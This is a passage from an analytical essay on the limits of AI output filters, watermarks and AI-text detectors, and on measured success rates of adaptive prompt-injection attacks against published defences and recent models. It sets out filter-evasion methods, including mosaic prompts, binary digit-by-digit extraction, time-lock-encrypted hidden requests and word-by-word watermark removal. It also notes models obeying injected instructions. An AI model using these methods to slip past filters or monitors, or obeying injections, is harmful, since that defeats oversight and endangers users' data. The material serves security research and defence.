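This proof sets an extremely demanding standard because it forbids any text that somebody might conceivably decode into something harmful, even a weather forecast. A real filter only has to judge what is likely. The swapping code is also useless to an attacker who doesn't already know y, and the codes that work without this knowledge, such as shifting letters, usually produce gibberish that a filter can block. Glukhov and colleagues add that the strict result doesn't cover a filter that examines the prompt and answer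 together. Rice's theorem again applies to such a filter, though, since the prompt can contain a program.

Their third argument doesn't rely on a secret code. An attacker can ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and put them together afterwards. For example, the attacker might ask for a company email telling the recipient to download an attachment, a function that records keystrokes in a file, and a function that emails a file to a server. Together, the answers make a working spying kit. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt.

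In the extreme case, a filter allows only two answers, such as "yes" and "no". The attacker tells the model to write out a forbidden text in binary and report one digit, with "yes" for 1 and "no" for 0, then repeats the request for each remaining digit. A page of 3,000 characters, at eight digits each, takes 24,000 requests. The attack works in principle against any filter that checks only answers and allows at least two.

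Mosaic prompts seem more worrying than the coding theorem, because people can use them on existing models with ordinary requests. But the attacker has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. If the pieces are as small as single letters, the model hasn't given the attacker any real help. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that companies should treat this as a security problem and rely more on monitoring users and limiting what a model can access.

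### Filters that are weaker than the model

Companies often put a small filter that uses little compute in front of a large model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no such filter can work. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the model, that the filter's builders can query the model but can't inspect its weights, that there are a great many possible ordinary prompts, and that the filter must let ordinary prompts through.

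In the proof, the attacker hides a harmful request behind a time-lock puzzle, which the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. To solve it, the model repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number n. Cryptographers believe that nobody can speed this up, even with many computers, without knowing the two prime numbers whose product is n.

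The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Suppose the primes are 7 and 11, so n is 77. Starting from 2, ten squarings give 16. The maker can instead subtract 1 from each prime and multiply the results to get 60. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2^10, or 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60. The answer is therefore 2^4, which is also 16. Real puzzles use primes with hundreds of digits and as many squarings as the maker likes.

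The attack then has three steps.

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and encrypts the harmful request with its answer. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random bits.
2. The attacker takes a small language model that writes innocent prompts. Such a model chooses its words partly at random, and the attacker supplies the string of bits in place of its random numbers. If "glad" and "happy" are equally likely, for instance, the next bit decides between them. The resulting prompt reads like any other.
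3. The large model works out from the wording which bits produced it, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.

A filter that could tell these prompts from innocent ones could also tell the encrypted bits from random ones without spending the time needed to solve the puzzle. That would contradict the assumption that time-lock puzzles are secure.

The third step is the weak point, because an ordinary model doesn't search its users' choice of words for hidden puzzles. Ball and colleagues had to construct a model that does, and they accept that its behaviour may be contrived. But they argue that contrived attacks in cryptography have often anticipated real ones. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that was thought to be theoretical until someone used it to steal over $60 million in 2016. This is a fair warning, especially for a company running a model someone else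 trained, since a hostile developer could build in the decoder. It gives much less reason to think that the filter on any particular model will fail this way.

Ball and colleagues also prove stronger versions in which the model helps the attacker. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, even a filter with far more computing power than the model can't detect the hidden requests. The same holds if the model has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt messages to it.

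Another theorem concerns filters on answers. For every model, there is a second model of about the same speed whose answers are harmful, but no efficient filter can tell them apart from the first model's. An imaginary judge, standing in for the outside world, decides what counts as harmful. In the proof, this judge solves a puzzle far too long for any real person or computer, so it is hard to see who would suffer the harm. The theorem is better understood as a warning about answers whose consequences are very hard to predict, such as a complicated business plan that has the hidden effect of excluding certain customers.

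Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters outside a model, but their theorems support a narrower claim. The theorems don't rule out filters that read the model's internal workings, and the main theorem doesn't cover a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that anyone with a trustworthy filter that powerful could use it instead of the untrusted model. But a company might reasonably run two equally capable models and have one check the other, without fully trusting either.

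### Why a watermark fades

The best-known impossibility proof for watermarks is by Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without noticeably lowering the quality of the text or image. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker has two tools:

- a quality judge, which can tell whether a new version answers the original prompt at least as well as the old one;
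- a random editor, which makes small changes, has a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and can eventually get from any good answer to any other without passing through a bad one.

The attacker replaces a few words and has the judge compare the result with the original. If the new version is at least as good, the attacker keeps it and edits it again. Otherwise the attacker discards it and tries another edit. This process is a random walk through the set of good answers. The attacker doesn't have to preserve the meaning, because a student who needs an essay, for example, will be just as happy with a different one that gets the same grade.

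The secret key in effect marks a small share of all the good answers, and the watermarked model picks from that share. The share has to be small, or the detector would often flag writing by people who had never used the model. Each edit makes the text depend a little less on its starting point, and neither the editor nor the judge uses the key. After enough steps, the text is therefore practically a random good answer, and the detector flags it no more often than its false-positive rate.

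If the walk needs t steps before its result barely depends on the starting text, and a share s of edits preserve quality, the attack takes on the order of t/s edits. With a false-positive rate of 10%, the basic theorem guarantees success about 45% of the time. The figure is this low because the theorem covers only starting texts of at least median quality. If the editor also works well from poorer texts, the figure approaches 90%, the highest possible.

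The theorem doesn't bound t, which could be enormous. The good answers might also fall into separate groups that small edits can't connect. Zhang and colleagues point out that if a prompt has only one good answer, the output can't be watermarked either, but this doesn't show that a large set of good answers is connected. Their experiments are better evidence. The attack removed three text watermarks and two image watermarks with minor loss of quality. In the text attacks, the editor was so much weaker than the watermarked model that GPT-4 preferred the model's writing to the editor's own in every comparison.

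Zhang and colleagues call their attack "not very efficient" and still see uses for weak watermarks, which survive only a stated range of changes. Such watermarks can catch people who make little effort to avoid detection and help developers keep AI text out of their training data. Zhang and colleagues expect progress in AI to help attackers more than defenders, because better models are better at judging and editing.

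This result also helps defenders whose filters rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. Ball and colleagues' last theorem shows that a hidden request gets through such a filter if the attacker embeds it with a watermark that survives the rewriting. But a filter that can freely rephrase the prompt can do what an attacker does to remove a watermark, so Zhang and colleagues' result suggests that the filter would remove the hidden request too.

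### Detecting AI text without a watermark

Without a watermark, a detector has to rely on natural differences between AI and human writing. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on every such detector. The limit depends on the total variation distance δ between the two kinds of text, which is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that AI text falls in the set and the probability that human text does. δ is 0 if the two kinds are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

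The proof is short. A detector flags some set of texts. By the definition of δ, the share of AI texts in that set can exceed the share of human texts by at most δ. So the detection rate is at most the false-positive rate plus δ. Averaging this limit over all false-positive rates gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + δ − δ²/2.

AUROC, a standard measure of detector performance, is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

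| Distance δ | Best possible AUROC | Most AI text caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.99 | 90% |

The last row shows that even when the two kinds of text hardly overlap, a detector that wrongly flags one human writer in a hundred must miss at least a tenth of AI text.

The proof is solid, but the claim that detection will keep getting harder also assumes that better models bring δ closer to zero. Sadasivan and colleagues support this with tests on small artificial models and on four sizes of GPT-2, where the estimated δ shrank as the models grew. That is thin evidence about modern chatbots, whose developers train them to be helpful assistants and not simply to imitate human writing. The limit is also much less of a problem for watermarked text, because watermarks are designed to increase δ, though paraphrasing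 can reduce it again.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that a detector can often examine more than one text. Suppose AI and human posts differ only in their use of one phrase, which appears in 55% of AI posts and 45% of human posts, so that δ is 0.1. With one post, the best guess is right 55% of the time. A detector that counts the phrase across 100 posts from the same account is right about 84% of the time, and with 400 posts about 98%.

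In their general formula, the number of samples needed to reach an AUROC of A grows in proportion to (1/δ²) log(1/(1 − A)), where δ is the distance between AI and human text. Halving that distance quadruples the number needed. Unless AI and human text are identical, enough samples will always separate them. Related samples help less, since sentences on the same topic partly repeat the same evidence. In an experiment with a simple detector, using two samples instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Paraphrasing lowered detection performance by about 15%, but longer texts still improved it.

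The two results are compatible, and together they imply that repeated attempts, which usually help the attacker, can help the defender. A propaganda account that posts a thousand times gives the detector a thousand samples, unless the operator spreads the posts over unlinked accounts. A student who hands in one short essay gives the detector much less text to analyze, and a false accusation in that case is particularly harmful.

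### Watermarks that nobody can see

*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) proves that a company can watermark a model's text so that nobody without the secret key can tell it from unwatermarked text with any realistic amount of computing, however many prompts they try. The watermark therefore can't noticeably lower quality. The chance of flagging text written without the key is negligible. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

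Christ and colleagues treat text as a string of bits. For each bit, the model gives a probability that it should be 1. Normally, a program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and outputs a 1 if u is no larger than that probability. The watermarked version computes u from a secret key instead. These numbers look random to anyone without the key, so the text looks the same as unwatermarked text.

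The detector recomputes the number u for each bit and scores the bit ln(1/u) if it is 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is 0. Unmarked text averages 1 point per bit. Watermarked text averages 1 + H ln 2, where H is the bit's entropy (1 for a fair coin toss, 0 for a certain outcome). Over 100 coin-toss bits, watermarked text scores about 169 and unmarked text about 100, give or take 10. If the model is 99% sure of every bit, the detector needs roughly 15,000 bits to separate the two as clearly. Watermarks in short or predictable answers therefore go undetected, and Christ and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for any undetectable watermark.

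Using the same numbers for every answer would reveal the pattern. So the model uses truly random numbers to write the opening of each answer, and the program combines that opening with the key to produce different numbers for the rest. The detector tries each stretch of a text as a possible opening.

An undetectable watermark can still be easy to remove. One such watermark survives only if a long enough passage of the model's output remains unbroken. A user can remove it by asking the model to put an emoji after every word, then deleting the emojis, which breaks up every passage of the original output.

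Christ and colleagues also prove that a user can remove any undetectable watermark if the model lets users fix the beginning of its answer. The first word of an answer has to follow the model's normal probabilities, or people could detect the watermark by asking the same question many times. So the attacker requests one word at a time, starting each new request with the earlier words already in place. This is expensive because each request resends all the earlier text. At 2023 prices for GPT-4, an answer of 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $0.48 normally and $960.36 with this attack. An answer of 800 tokens would have cost about $9.64 instead of $0.05.

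Later work tries to make undetectable watermarks harder to remove. Golowich and Moitra (2024) aim for watermarks that survive when an adversary inserts, deletes or replaces a constant fraction of the text. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* extends the idea to images by hiding the signal in the random noise from which an image generator starts. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) presents a practical scheme tested for robustness and a separate theoretical scheme proven undetectable. These results are consistent with *Watermarks in the Sand*, whose attacker can keep editing until nothing of the original remains.

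### From a possible attack to a successful one

How much these proofs help a real attacker depends partly on where the attack runs. The random walk can run on the attacker's own computer. But reading out a forbidden page digit by digit takes 24,000 requests to the company's servers, and removing a watermark word by word from a long answer takes 8,000. These two attacks produce repetitive patterns that a monitor could easily learn to recognise. Even if each request carried only a 0.1% risk of a ban, an attacker with one account would have about a 0.03% chance of completing 8,000 requests.

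The proofs also differ in how much work they leave to the attacker. Rice's theorem gives no method for writing useful malware that a particular filter will miss, whereas *Watermarks in the Sand* gives a complete method for its attack, and the code is public. Later attackers only have to run such a tool, so the difficulty of finding an attack protects the defender only until somebody shares it.

The attack can also lower quality, because the random walk assumes a perfect judge and a real one will sometimes approve a slightly worse version. In the text experiments, GPT-4 judged the originals slightly better on average. A spammer probably wouldn't care, but someone faking a news photograph has to be more careful, because a visible flaw can expose the fake even after the watermark is gone.

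## Experiments on prompt-injection defences against attackers who adapt

Proofs can establish that an attack exists, but experiments are needed to measure how often real attacks work. For prompt injection, the measured success rate depends mostly on whether the attacker has studied the defence. Many defences stop nearly all of a fixed list of old attacks but fail against an attacker who keeps revising the hidden text.

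In a typical experiment, an AI agent in a simulated office gets an ordinary task, such as summarising a user's messages. One of the messages contains an instruction from the attacker, for example to delete a file. The attack succeeds if the agent obeys. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, follows this pattern.

### Twelve defences, tested again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For most of the defences, the inventors had reported attack success rates near zero, but when the team adapted its attacks to each defence, it succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

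| Defence | How it works | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay attention to it | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | over 95% |
| RPO (against jailbreaks) | Adds a computer-optimised safety instruction to the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers (against jailbreaks) | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
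| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate model as a filter | over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model as a filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether incoming text distracts a model from repeating a secret word | over 80% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

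The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Nasr and colleagues tested each defence in roughly the way its inventors had. For Data Sentinel, for example, the figure is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker substituted for the user's.

All the attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes a text, scores how close it came to working, keeps the best candidates and revises them. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

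- Gradient attacks use the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes of wording would help. They require access to the weights, and Nasr and colleagues found them unreliable for text.
- Reinforcement learning trains a second model to write attacks by rewarding it when they work.
- Search keeps a pool of promising texts and asks a language model for variations on them, much as a breeder selects animals.
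- People write attacks by hand. More than 500 entered an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

The competitors beat every challenge. On a subset of cases that both people and the search program attempted, the program succeeded on 69% and the people collectively succeeded on 100%. A challenge counted as beaten if any one of hundreds of people solved it. That is the right measure for a product that anyone on the internet can attack, but it isn't the success rate of a typical attacker.

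The MELON defence detects injections by running the agent twice. The first run is normal, and MELON records the agent's actions. For the second, it replaces the user's request with a harmless instruction to summarise the same material. If the agent repeats an action, the user's request can't have caused it, so the material must contain an injection. An injection can evade this check by working in the first run but not the second. The search program found such injections often enough to succeed 76% of the time without information about MELON's design and 95% of the time with it, so keeping the design secret helped, but not by much.

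The filters failed because many of the successful injections looked like office procedure and presented the harmful action as a routine step in the user's task. A filter that checks such text out of context can't block it without also blocking a lot of genuine office procedure, and the filters already had a higher false-positive rate than the other defences.

### Why the first results looked so good

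The attacks included in AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Different attacks raised the success rates against the same defences above 95%. A fixed test mainly measures whether a defence can handle attacks that its developers could already have seen, and some developers had trained their models on similar attacks.

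Researchers had already learned this lesson with images. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, with small changes that make a model misclassify it. Researchers described the problem in 2013 and 2014, and many published defences followed, but variants of simple, known attacks broke most of them. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini, who later co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*, and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting such images. The approach that held up to a meaningful degree was to generate new attacks against the model throughout its training, but this protected it only against the kinds of attack used.

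Nasr and colleagues think language models are now tested less well than image models were a decade ago. Image researchers had programs that reliably found attacks with little computation. The equivalents for text are slow and often fail. One well-known gradient attack takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to write a 20-token suffix. The inventors of a defence might therefore run a weak version of such a program, see it fail and report that their defence works.

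### How much help the attackers had

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and say they weren't trying to measure how hard each defence was to break. The reinforcement-learning attack made 160 attempts per case, in 32 sessions of five rounds. When the search program attacked a filter, it received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each try, which someone emailing a stranger's assistant would not get.

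That attacker may be able to practise first, though. Three of the four filters are small models that their developers have published, so anyone can run them on their own computer and see the scores. The fourth, Model Armor, is Google's proprietary product, so practising against it means sending queries to Google. The experiment is therefore a fairly realistic test of the published filters, but is more generous to the attacker when the filter is proprietary.

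The measured rates are also for single defences, though Nasr and colleagues say their attacks got past combinations of guardrails too. They accept that filters are worth having against careless or opportunistic attackers. So the results are strong evidence that none of the 12 defences can by itself protect something valuable from a patient attacker, but they don't show how many of a company's attackers would be that patient.

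### What repeated attempts add

Newer models are much harder to hijack, even without a separate filter, because developers now train them to ignore injected instructions. The improvement is clearest in tests that measure how often attacks succeed after different numbers of attempts.

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the security firm Gray Swan tested it with very strong prompt injections. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If all attempts had been independent and equally likely to work, the success rate would have been 38% after ten attempts, which is close to the measured rate, and 99% after 100, which is far above it.

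The most likely explanation is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of succeeding against 63% of the targets and no chance against the other 37%. The overall success rate would then be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after 100, almost exactly as measured. But these three rates don't prove that the remaining targets are immune. Each attempt against them may have a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding, so a patient enough attacker would get through eventually. The attempts may also have been similar to one another, so a model that resisted the first 50 would probably resist the next 50.

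An earlier jailbreak study makes the more pessimistic reading plausible. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) repeated harmful requests with random changes, such as altered capitalisation. The success rate rose roughly as a power law up to 10,000 attempts, when it reached 89% against OpenAI's GPT-4o. The study tested 2024 models with requests that came from the user, so its numbers don't carry over to injections against current agents, but the power-law pattern may.

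Anthropic has since retired an older Gray Swan benchmark because its models were close to the maximum score. It now reports a harder one, the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which Gray Swan built with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several developers. The benchmark grew out of a public competition that drew about 272,000 attempts. For the new version, participants attacked models in 28 further scenarios, and the organisers kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, gives these results, to which the last column adds the prediction of the simple formula:

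| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Prediction for 15 equal, independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

The measured rates are again lower than predicted, and they vary widely between companies. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best model from a developer other than Anthropic, and 43.9% of the time against the weakest version of GPT-5.6. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included some, so the comparison if anything understates Claude's lead.

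This is still Anthropic's test of its own product, and it has a weakness that Nasr and colleagues would recognise. It uses a fixed set of 1,130 attacks that people wrote against other models, and Anthropic warns in the same document that fixed sets can give a false sense of security. The figure of 2.0% within 15 attempts therefore applies to an attacker who has a good collection of old injections but doesn't write a new one for Opus 5.

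A low average success rate can also allow a lot of harm, because many agents may read the same injection on a public web page. If 100,000 agents read it and 0.2% obey, the attacker gets 200 victims. In practice the number would probably be close to zero or much higher than 200, since all the agents see the same text and many run the same model. An attacker can first test different texts on a personal account and choose one that works.

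Later Claude models seem to have kept or extended the gains. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on the Gray Swan benchmark. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the model was similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, but more likely than earlier models to follow certain malicious instructions.

OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. According to the news site VentureBeat, the company's only reported figures for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, covered resistance to known attacks that arrive through connectors, which link the model to outside services. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) described a model trained through self-play to find weaknesses in the company's other models. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models had already saturated the usual robustness tests. According to Cross's *GPT-6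 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), OpenAI reported 97.13% robustness to indirect injection for GPT-6 Sol in October.

A score of 97.13% means that 2.87% of attacks worked, but it doesn't show how much an attacker would gain by retrying. If each attempt has a 2.87% chance of working on any target, an attacker has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. If attacks always work on 2.87% of targets and never on the rest, retrying on the same target doesn't help.

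### Coding, desktop and browser

How easily a model can be hijacked can depend on the setting. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them, as VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's figures. Those last two percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number of desktop scenarios in Anthropic's later tests. If this test also used 14, a different result in one scenario would change the rate by about seven percentage points.

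The tests for Opus 5 cover the same kinds of work. In the coding and desktop tests, Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacking tool, has 200 attempts per scenario. The browser test uses injections from professional attackers, with ten attempts per scenario. The table gives the share of attempts that worked, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. All figures are for models with extended thinking, which lets them reason before they act.

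| Setting | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Desktop | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

The desktop result shows how uneven the risk is. A rate of 0.54% over 2,800 attempts means about 15 successes, and all of them came in one scenario. About 7.5% of the attempts in that scenario worked, while all 200 attempts failed in each of the other 13. If the successes had been spread at random, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine scenarios.

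The browser failures cluster too. Without safeguards, about 48 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, all in 11 scenarios where more than 40% of attempts worked. An attacker who can identify and target vulnerable situations will succeed far more often than the average rate. But an attacker who needs access to one particular person's assistant may find that every attempt fails.

Coding results from different months aren't directly comparable. The attack success rate was zero for Opus 4.6 in February, but attacks on the newer Opus 4.8 succeeded in more than half the scenarios in the July table. The newer model may be less robust, but harder scenarios or a better attacker are at least as likely to explain the difference. Even the July test probably overstates Opus 5's robustness somewhat, because Gray Swan tuned the coding attacker on earlier models before using it on Opus 5.

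More capable models aren't always safer. In the browser test, attackers had a 5.9% success rate against Claude Mythos Preview, VentureBeat reported in May. The rate against its successor, Mythos 5, was 29.7% in July, in what appears to be the same test, since both sets of results give 31.5% for Opus 4.8. Yet Mythos 5 did slightly better than Opus 5 in coding. A company that upgrades its model may therefore reopen a weakness it thought it had fixed.

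The zero in the browser row comes from "auto mode", in which one safeguard inspects what the agent reads and another blocks dangerous actions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presents this result as a possible breakthrough, but also cites OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. No attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, but the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. Making ten attempts per scenario doesn't lower this limit much, because when one attempt fails in a scenario, the others tend to fail too.

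Security firms continue to find attacks that work. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built around long business tasks, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company sells protection against such attacks and so has an interest in finding them, but that doesn't change the fact that the attacks worked.

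### Six thousand failures

In 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to steal a secret from an AI assistant by emailing it. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had a short list of rules against revealing credentials or obeying commands in emails. Willison (2026) reports in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and none succeeded. Willison has long been sceptical of defences against prompt injection, but he took the result as a sign that training models to resist it is working. He still advises against using such an assistant where an injection could do irreversible damage.

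If each attempt had the same chance p of working, independently of the others, zero successes in 6,000 attempts makes a success rate above about one in 2,000 unlikely. The chance of 6,000 failures is (1 − p)^6000, which drops below 5% when p is more than about 0.05%. At a rate of one in 2,000, an attacker would have even odds of succeeding at least once in about 1,400 attempts, and someone who sent one email to each of 100,000 similar assistants could expect 50 successes.

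The attempts weren't really independent, though, because each person made three on average and probably varied a single idea. If each person's attempts are counted as one, for a total of 2,000, the limit rises to about 0.15%.

More importantly, people differ in skill. Suppose one person in 1,000 knows a technique that would work every time. The chance that a random group of 2,000 includes no such person is 0.999^2000, or about 14%. The challenge can't rule out that such people exist but none took part, and those who know the best techniques have little reason to reveal them for a stranger's test secret. Anthropic's automated attacker hijacked the same model, Opus 4.6, through the screen on 17.8% of first attempts. The email challenge gave attackers a narrower way in and a single goal that the assistant's rules explicitly forbade.

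The challenge is good evidence about amateurs, which is useful because most attackers are amateurs. It also provided an accidental lesson about rate limits when so many emails arrived that Google suspended the assistant's account. The attempts cost Irarrázaval about $500 in model fees, or eight cents each, while the senders paid almost nothing.

### Limiting what an injection can do

The defences described so far all try to stop a model from obeying an injection. Another approach is to assume that the model sometimes will and restrict what happens next.

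The simplest restriction is to limit the assistant's permissions. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out. An assistant that lacks any one of these can't leak private data to an attacker, even if an injection fools it completely. For instance, an assistant that summarises web pages but can't open the user's email can't leak those emails. But many useful products need all three. An email assistant has to read incoming messages, search old ones and send replies.

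*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a design that tries to keep all three and control how information moves between them. It works in three steps.

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. This model never reads emails or web pages, so an injection can't change its plan.
2. Another model reads the untrusted material and extracts what the program needs, such as a date or an address. It can't take any actions.
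3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels every piece of data with its origin. Before each action, it checks the labels against a set of rules.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to send a confidential report to the address in Anna's last email, and an attacker has put a false address in that email. The reading model may well extract the false address. But the address is labelled as coming from an email, and a rule can block confidential files from being sent to such an address unless the user confirms it. The attacker also can't add a new step, such as forwarding the rest of the mailbox, because the program was complete before any model read the email.

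On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee in place, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84% an undefended agent completed. Open-ended requests are a particular problem. If the user writes "do whatever my manager's email asks", the planning model can't write the program without access to the email's contents.

The guarantee covers only actions, so an injection can still make a summary false or misleading. It also depends on somebody writing sensible rules and on users reading confirmation requests before they click. Microsoft has developed a similar system called FIDES, which tracks the flow of information to block injections deterministically, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. A deterministic block doesn't rely on a model's judgement, so it has no failure rate that an attacker can exploit by making more attempts.

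Software that forbids an action outright changes the asymmetry more than a better filter would, because repeated attempts don't improve the attacker's chances unless the software or its rules contain a mistake. Such mistakes are likely, but the defender can look for them in a fairly small amount of ordinary code and fix them permanently. Anderson suggested making the security-critical part of a system small enough to search completely, though in 2001 he thought this was commercially unlikely. It looks more practical for AI agents, if companies will accept agents that do somewhat less.

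Five of the people who designed CaMeL also co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*. The paper's attack results count against defences that rely on a model to recognise an injection, but these five researchers evidently think a different kind of defence can succeed.

### Is one successful attack enough to reject a defence?

Nasr and colleagues don't count a defence as robust if any adaptive attack beats it. They hold that no experiment can prove robustness, and that the most a researcher can do is try hard to break a defence and fail. Zhang complains that in AI security research an attack paper needs only one success while a defence has to work everywhere, and that complaint applies to this standard.

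The complaint has some merit. Shade found working attacks on both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in coding, so the two models rate the same by the standard of Nasr and colleagues. But attackers succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against one and 0.56% against the other. A user would care about that difference, yet a researcher who achieved it might struggle to publish it as a successful defence. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues also chose the attack they thought most likely to work.

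Yet older tests were biased in the other direction. Inventors chose the attacks for testing their own defences and reported attack success rates near zero, and a company that relied on those numbers would have been badly misled. Judging a defence by its worst result also makes practical sense, because less skilled attackers can copy a published method. An academic defence that could be broken with 160 automated attempts per case wasn't close to adequate, whether or not that standard is fair.

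Much of the remaining disagreement is about which attacker to assume. Anthropic argues that its tests deliberately favour the attacker, because real attackers don't know the exact set-up of their target and risk detection with each attempt. Both points are fair for a customised system inside a company, but weaker for a popular consumer product, where an attacker can practise in private.

A pass-or-fail verdict leaves out all of this. Evaluations would be more informative if they reported the success rate after one, ten and 100 attempts, what the attacker knew, what feedback the attacker received and how often the defence interfered with harmless work. Anthropic's system cards already do part of this. Nasr and colleagues mention the cost of their attacks as a question for future work. It is probably the most useful question to answer next, because a defence that can be broken with $10 of computing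 and one that requires $100,000 are both "broken" but protect very different things.

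## Experiments on stacked safeguards and the cost of breaking them

Companies usually put several safeguards around a model, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Researchers have recently begun to measure how often these safeguards fail together and to estimate how much time and money an attack takes. Those estimates are more informative about a safeguard than whether anyone has ever broken it.

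### Three meanings of failing together

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, applied seven safeguards to two older open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. The strongest was a guard model, a separate AI model that classifies requests and answers as safe or harmful. Two were probes, simple classifiers that read the protected model's internal activity. Two checked for improbable or odd-looking text. One added a safety reminder to the model's instructions, and the last changed random characters in several copies of a prompt and followed the majority of the resulting answers.

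Two safeguards can fail together in three senses:

- The same harmful requests get past both when the attacker writes a new prompt for each safeguard.
- The same prompt gets past both.
- An attacker who targets the two together gets past the combination.

The multiplication rule for independent failures applies to a single prompt that both safeguards see, but a company needs to know how well the safeguards work together. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that an earlier version of their work measured shared requests but described them as shared inputs.

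Alotaibi and Ahmed first tested whether different safeguards fail on the same requests, using a program that searched for a working prompt for each of 100 harmful requests. On Vicuna, leaving out the guard model, the correlation between any two safeguards' failures was between 0.49 and 0.65. They also ran the same attack three times on Vicuna with no safeguard, and the successes in those runs had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded that average by more than 0.03, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in this experiment, so the correlations between safeguards aren't strong evidence of shared blind spots.

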